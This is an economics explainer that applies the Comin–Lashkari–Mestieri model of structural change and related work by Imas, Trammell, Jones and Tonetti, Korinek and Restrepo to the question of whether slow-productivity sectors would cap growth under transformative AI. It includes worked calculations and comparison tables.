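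The difference between chained and fixed prices is much larger. After twenty years, the fast sector produces about 25 times its initial output and the stagnant sector 2.3 times. Total output has risen 13.7-fold at year 0 prices, but this values every additional unit of the fast good at the price people paid when it was scarce. At year 20 prices, output has risen only 2.4-fold. The new living standard would have cost 3.8 times the original budget at the initial prices, so the chained measure of 4.0 is quite close to what the household has gained.

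Measured growth can therefore be low even when people's lives have improved greatly. In year 30 the economy grows by only 1.5 percent, but consumption is almost five times what it was before the boom. Growth has slowed because most of the possible gain has already happened. If the stagnant sector's productivity never grew, growth would fade to zero and the total gain would equal the ceiling.

### Growth in the long run

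The scenario above leaves out capital, which the paper's full model includes. Proposition 1 in Comin and colleagues gives the rate at which C eventually grows when each sector's productivity improves at a constant rate. For σ below 1, it is the lowest value, across all sectors, of

[(1+γ₀)^(αᵢ/(1−α₀)) · (1+γᵢ)]^(1/εᵢ) − 1.

γᵢ is productivity growth in sector i, and γ₀ is productivity growth in making investment goods such as machines and buildings. Capital's share of costs is αᵢ in sector i and α₀ in the investment sector. The first factor in the brackets is the growth a sector gets from using more capital, and the second is the sector's own productivity growth. Together they give the growth of output per person if everyone worked in that sector. The exponent 1/εᵢ converts this into growth of C, since output of a good with a high ε must grow more for each step up in living standards.

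The paper sets α at 0.33 in every sector and productivity growth at 2.9 percent for agriculture, 1.3 percent for manufacturing and investment goods, and 1.1 percent for services. The formula then gives 1.45 percent for services, 1.95 percent for manufacturing and about 101 percent for agriculture. Services have the lowest value, so they set the long-run rate and their share of spending approaches 100 percent. The agriculture figure means that food would hold back the economy only if living standards would otherwise double every year, not that food output doubles every year.

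Slow productivity growth alone therefore doesn't make a sector the bottleneck. If agriculture improved no faster than services, it would still allow C to grow by 41 percent a year.

If AI raises productivity growth in consumer manufacturing from 1.3 to 30 percent and changes nothing else, the long-run growth rate remains exactly 1.45 percent, but the economy approaches it sooner. In the original calibration, manufacturing's share of spending eventually takes about 285 years to halve. With 30 percent productivity growth, it takes less than six years.

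### Cheap capital as a way out

The paper assumes that productivity grows at the same rate in manufacturing and in investment goods. This calculation separates the two, which greatly changes the result. If productivity in investment goods also grows by 30 percent a year, the formula for services gives 12.4 percent instead of 1.45 percent, even though productivity in services still grows by 1.1 percent. Measured in services per person, growth is 15 percent.

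This happens because every sector uses capital. The capital stock eventually grows by 48 percent a year, and the model assumes that each 1 percent of extra capital raises the output of services by 0.33 percent. Hospitals and schools can therefore keep increasing their output by adding equipment, even if their methods don't improve.

The weak point of Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's model is its Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1. An extra 1 percent of capital then adds the same percentage to output however much equipment each nurse already has. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) examine a closely related case, in which machines can build more machines without workers but consumer goods still need labour. Consumption can grow rapidly if the production of consumer goods is Cobb–Douglas,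 but they set this case aside because it depends so heavily on that exact assumption. In their reading of the evidence, the elasticity today is at most 1. If it is below 1 in consumer goods, growth in consumption is still limited by how fast technology makes workers more productive.

Suppose the elasticity between capital and labour in services is 0.5 and labour initially earns 67 percent of income. Even unlimited capital then raises output per worker only once, by a factor of 1/0.67, or about 1.5. After that, services can grow only through their own productivity, at 1.1 percent a year, which means C grows at 0.9 percent. The assumption about capital and labour therefore changes the long-run growth rate from 12 percent to less than 1 percent, a far larger effect than that of any estimated income parameter.

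A smaller problem is that the paper's own calibration fails one of the proposition's conditions. The proposition guarantees a steady growth path only if β(1+γ*)^(1−θ) lies between two bounds, where γ* is the long-run growth rate of C, β measures patience and θ measures how strongly households prefer even consumption over time. With the paper's values, β = 0.96 and θ = 2.2, this expression is 0.944, below the lower bound of 0.994. The condition also fails when investment goods improve by 30 percent a year, where the expression is 0.834 and the lower bound is 0.879.

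The lower bound is unnecessary here because all sectors have the same capital share. The equations for the long-run capital stock therefore reduce to those of an ordinary one-sector growth model and have exactly one solution. The upper bound is still needed, and it holds in both cases. So the 12.4 percent figure is consistent with the model, though the interest rate measured in services is then 38 percent a year, compared with 7.8 percent in the original calibration.

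The economy would also take time to reach that path, because it has to build the capital first. Comin and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with too little capital and find that structural change slows the build-up. In their model, the interest rate takes 9.1 years to fall from 200 to 150 percent of its long-run level, compared with 4.4 years in a standard growth model.

These calculations all hold the stagnant sector's productivity growth fixed, which may be too pessimistic. In a later model, presented in *The Structural Transformation of Innovation* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2025), innovation responds to demand, so the growing market for services attracts more innovation. They find that the Baumol effect will have a minimal impact on future productivity, and that growth may even recover as services become more innovative. In the 2021 formula, each extra percentage point of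 services productivity growth adds about 0.8 points to the long-run growth of C, as long as services remain the bottleneck.

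## Which part of the economy would hold growth back under AI?

The limit on growth depends heavily on how large the stagnant sector is and how easily other goods and services can replace its output. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated substitution among farm products, manufactured goods and services, but AI's effects differ by task, even within services. A clinic sells paperwork, diagnosis and reassurance as a single service, and AI may speed up the first two but not the third. Filippucci and colleagues project the largest productivity gains from AI in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in activities that rely on manual tasks.

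Rising incomes increase demand on both sides of this line. In *Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization*, Comin, Danieli and Mestieri find that people shift their spending toward sectors that employ many high-skill and many low-skill workers as they get richer. In their model, this shift accounts for 90 percent of the rise in low-skill occupations' share of US wages between 1980 and 2016, and 35 percent of the rise in high-skill occupations' share.

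### Fast and slow services

Whether income effects help growth depends on which services AI speeds up. In the nine-sector estimates of Comin and colleagues, ε is 2.17 for finance, insurance and real estate and 1.18 for community, social and personal services. The table applies the ceiling formula to an economy with only these two groups, each with half of initial spending. It shows how many times living standards could rise if one group became free and the other never improved. The rise is measured by what the new standard of living would have cost at the initial prices. The table's figures are calculations from the paper's formulas, not its findings.

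| Group that becomes free | Stagnant group | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance, real estate | Community, social, personal | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Equal income parameters | Equal income parameters | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Community, social, personal | Finance, insurance, real estate | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The gap in ε is now about 1, compared with 0.2 between services and manufacturing, so the income effect matters much more. At σ = 0.5, swapping the two groups changes the ceiling about as much as lowering σ to 0.10 does.

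But a favourable income effect cannot remove the limit. If labour is the only input and productivity in the stagnant group never grows, the price of the group's services rises at the same rate as incomes. The group's share of spending is then its initial share multiplied by C^((1−σ)ε). If σ is below 1 and ε is positive, that share rises whenever living standards (C) rise.

### Work that people want from people

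Productivity may keep growing slowly in some services because buyers want a human to provide them. The economist Alex Imas makes this argument in *What will be scarce?* (2026), which is the most direct use of the 2021 paper in the debate about AI. His "relational sector" consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. As AI makes other things cheap, real incomes rise and people spend a larger share of their money on this sector. The Baumol effect adds to this shift by making human services relatively more expensive.

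Imas's claim is about where people will spend and work. He accepts that labour's share of total income may fall and argues only that it will not shrink to zero. He makes no growth forecast, although he argues that demand for human services makes an economic collapse from satiated demand less likely. For jobs, he considers Baumol's cost disease "a feature, not a bug", but the same shift of spending toward work whose productivity grows slowly pulls down growth.

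Imas relies on the 2019 draft's estimate that income effects account for over 75 percent of structural change, but that estimate does not apply to an AI boom. The 2021 paper also has no relational sector. The nearest category is probably community, social and personal services, which has the lowest income parameter of the three service groups. Restaurants and hotels fit Imas's argument better, but the paper groups them with trade.

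His other evidence starts with household budgets. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Spending in these categories covers human contact along with everything else a restaurant or university sells.

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, uses data on all consumer spending and finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. If this reflects nonhomothetic preferences, economic growth raises labour's share of income through an income effect, while technology can lower it. But a service can be labour-intensive only because no machine can do it yet. If AI becomes able to give good legal advice, rich people may keep buying a lot of it without employing many lawyers.

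The experiments test the human element more directly. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, varying the number of copies and what they told bidders about AI's role. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-made print by 21 percent. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. These results show that some buyers care about more than the physical product, but not how that preference changes with income, which is what ε measures, or whether it extends from art to nursing.

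### Would new machine-made goods reverse the shift?

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch, objected in a comment on Imas's essay that comparisons between rich and poor today leave out goods not yet invented. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Average incomes have risen hundreds of times over since then, but performers' share of total spending is still close to zero. Trammell attributes this to people inventing new things to buy that needed no human performance.

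In a joint interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian in 1400 trying to predict the effects of automation. Assuming no new goods would appear, the Mongolian might have forecast that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell's central prediction is that new machine-made goods will again keep the share of spending on human work small, though he says it could go either way.

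Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. In many jobs, machines could take over most of the tasks while customers still pay extra for the part a person does, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis and offering support. The relevant sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also argued that today's rich still spend heavily on human services even though they have automated substitutes, which the medieval rich did not.

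Trammell answered that the substitutes available later will differ from today's. A future middle class could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend a smaller share on human services, because it will have other things to buy. He also granted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the relational share may have risen over time and could keep rising.

Trammell's argument is a convincing warning against using the budgets of today's rich as a forecast. It does not show that human services will shrink, because singers are a tiny part of what Imas has in mind. Imas shows that the category is large, but his employment figure counts whole jobs, including tasks that customers might gladly leave to a machine. Researchers would need to measure how much people pay for the human part of a service, and measure it again as new alternatives appear, to settle the question.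 Imas told Patel that the data to identify relational jobs do not exist.

The outcome that is better for workers would limit growth more. Fifty million jobs are about three in ten US jobs. If productivity in all of those jobs stagnated and the rest of the economy's output became free, living standards could rise at most roughly tenfold at σ = 0.5 and fivefold at σ = 0.26, according to the ceiling formula with equal income parameters. If new machine-made goods reduced the human share to a few percent, the ceiling would be far higher.

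The 2021 demand system cannot predict which will happen, because its list of goods is fixed. With σ below 1, every good on the list is essential, so adding a new one lowers the living standard that a given budget can buy, whereas a useful invention should raise it.

### New goods can also lower measured growth

Even full automation would not guarantee fast GDP growth. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows this with an economy that produces a single good and grows by 2 percent a year. Each time the quantity of this good doubles, the value of an additional unit halves. Then a new technology fully automates production and makes possible a second good, for which the value of an additional unit never falls.

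At first, productivity grows by 30 percent a year for both goods. People already have enough of the old good, so all additional spending goes to the new one, until the old good makes up 1/67 of spending. From then on, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in the new good stops growing. The old good's share stays at 1/67 because its price halves whenever its quantity doubles. Measured GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so it is 100/67 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent. Without the new good, GDP would grow by 100 percent a year, although everyone would be worse off.

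In the usual version of the Baumol effect, the good whose productivity grows slowly already exists and machines cannot make it, whereas in Trammell's example machines make everything. Jess Riedel argued in a comment on Trammell's post that the mechanism is still essentially Baumol's, since growth would slow in the same way if the second good had always been available but people had been too poor to want it. On that reading, the slowdown comes from the shape of preferences. The example is an extreme case of an income effect, because every extra dollar goes to the second good.

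Trammell does not consider this a strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks sufficiently advanced AI is much more likely than not to eventually push world growth above 10 percent a year. A new good that improved faster than average would raise measured growth instead of lowering it.

### Substitution between tasks

Most models of AI and growth leave out household demand and choose an elasticity of substitution between tasks, whereas Comin and colleagues estimate one between sectors. The task elasticity describes, for example, how well a builder can make up for fewer site inspections with more detailed drawings, while the sector elasticity describes how readily households give up restaurant meals for a bigger house. The two need not be equal, and an economy can have bottlenecks among tasks and among sectors at the same time.

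Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. One survey of the literature puts the capital-labour elasticity at 0.3 on average, while two recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if tasks are complements.

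They calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by only 18 percent. If s is the share of GDP that the automated tasks account for, the formula is

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The exponent is smaller than the 1/(1−σ) in the ceiling formula because this version keeps the amount of work in all other tasks unchanged. If the freed workers could take over any of the remaining work, the gain would be about 78 percent.

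The full model also automates research, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole US business sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Income becomes infinite only if no task needs people. If 3 percent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year.

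Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier version of the model. In that version, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI, and its parameters come from decades in which AI played little part. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines.

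The point about directed research is the most serious, because such research could shorten how long any particular bottleneck lasts. Digital workers change less than they seem to, because the model already lets capital replace people completely within a task. A digital worker therefore resembles capital that improves very fast. Coey offers no alternative forecast and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

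The model also has the same difficulty with novelty as the 2021 demand system. Jones and Tonetti note that adding tasks to a list of complements could easily reduce output, so they treat inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks. For example, tilling the soil remains one task whether a farmer uses an ox or a satellite-guided tractor.

### Fast growth despite a bottleneck

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) also treats tasks as complements, with σ = 0.5, but in its extreme scenario US growth reaches 15.4 percent a year by the start of 2030. GDP is then 32 percent above its path without AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

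In this scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work that people did before. That work accounts for 18 percent of all costs, and AI does it for less than half the original cost. Even if AI did this work for free, productivity would rise by at most 49 percent under the ceiling formula, compared with 13 percent in the scenario. Much of the remaining rise in GDP comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be. If investors responded less to higher returns, GDP would be 21 percent above its no-AI path instead of 32 percent.

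Growth is so high because AI spreads through all this work in about three and a half years. The choice of σ hardly matters at this stage. Lowering it from 0.5 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, while holding wages and the cost of capital fixed, reduces the productivity gain only from about 13 to 12 percent. A low σ limits growth much more once AI does most of the work.

The Baumol effect already appears in wages. Pay in occupations that AI does not affect is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, while pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower. These cognitive occupations include teachers, nurses, counsellors and clergy, whose work Imas expects to keep its value. Korinek and colleagues classify occupations by whether AI can affect their tasks, while Imas classifies them by whether customers want a human, so the same job can be exposed to AI under the first classification and keep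 its value under the second.

### Modest gains and the very long run

Filippucci and colleagues find only a small Baumol effect, for the reasons given in the previous section. Their assumptions about AI are moderate. In their *Supplemental Appendix*, they review seven studies of workers using AI and find an average productivity gain of 37 percent in the tasks studied. They project that AI will add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, more than the 0.25 to 0.6 points in an earlier version of their work, which the OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024) summarises.

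The drag is small at this pace. Suppose half the economy gains 1.8 percentage points a year and the other half nothing, for an average of 0.9. If σ = 0.5 and workers can move freely, ten years of the Baumol effect would reduce annual growth by roughly 0.04 percentage points.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at the opposite extreme, an economy in which computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. If only people do some bottleneck work, the price of that work rises as the rest of the economy expands, until automating it is profitable, however much computing power that takes. The price rise behind the Baumol effect therefore ends the bottleneck. Growth then follows the growth of computing power,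 and labour's share of income approaches zero even though total wages are higher than before AI.

The argument depends on the assumption that enough computing power can replace any kind of work. Restrepo defends it by suggesting that an AI that matched the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was always available might more than make up for the missing human touch. This is plausible when people want the result of the therapy, but computing power cannot supply another person's attention to those who want it for its own sake. Restrepo accepts that people may continue to do hospitality work and live performance, but expects such work to be supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without it expanding or becoming ever more expensive. In a demand system with σ below 1, no good is supplementary in this sense.

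### Why the answers differ

| Model | What σ describes | Income effect in demand | Horizon | Result for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks, 0.3 | No | Decades, up to 2200 | 2.5% a year by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Tasks, 0.5 | No | 2030 | 15.4% a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Final demand for 65 industries' output | None stated | Ten years | Up to 0.9 points a year extra |
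| Restrepo | No single value | No | Unlimited | Follows computing power |

The disagreements come mostly from how fast AI spreads and whether any essential work stays with people. Over a few years, rapid adoption can produce very high growth even if tasks are strong complements, because the economy is still far from its ceiling. Over several decades, the result depends on whether the last tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti find that growth either explodes or becomes slow again, depending on whether a few percent of tasks remain human, while Restrepo assumes that any work left to people is inessential.

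An income effect would matter most in those long-run cases. If the last human tasks belong to services that richer people want much more of, spending concentrates on them sooner and growth slows earlier than if they belong to services with a low ε. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot distinguish these cases, because it combines all tasks into a single final good that people want in the same form at every level of income.
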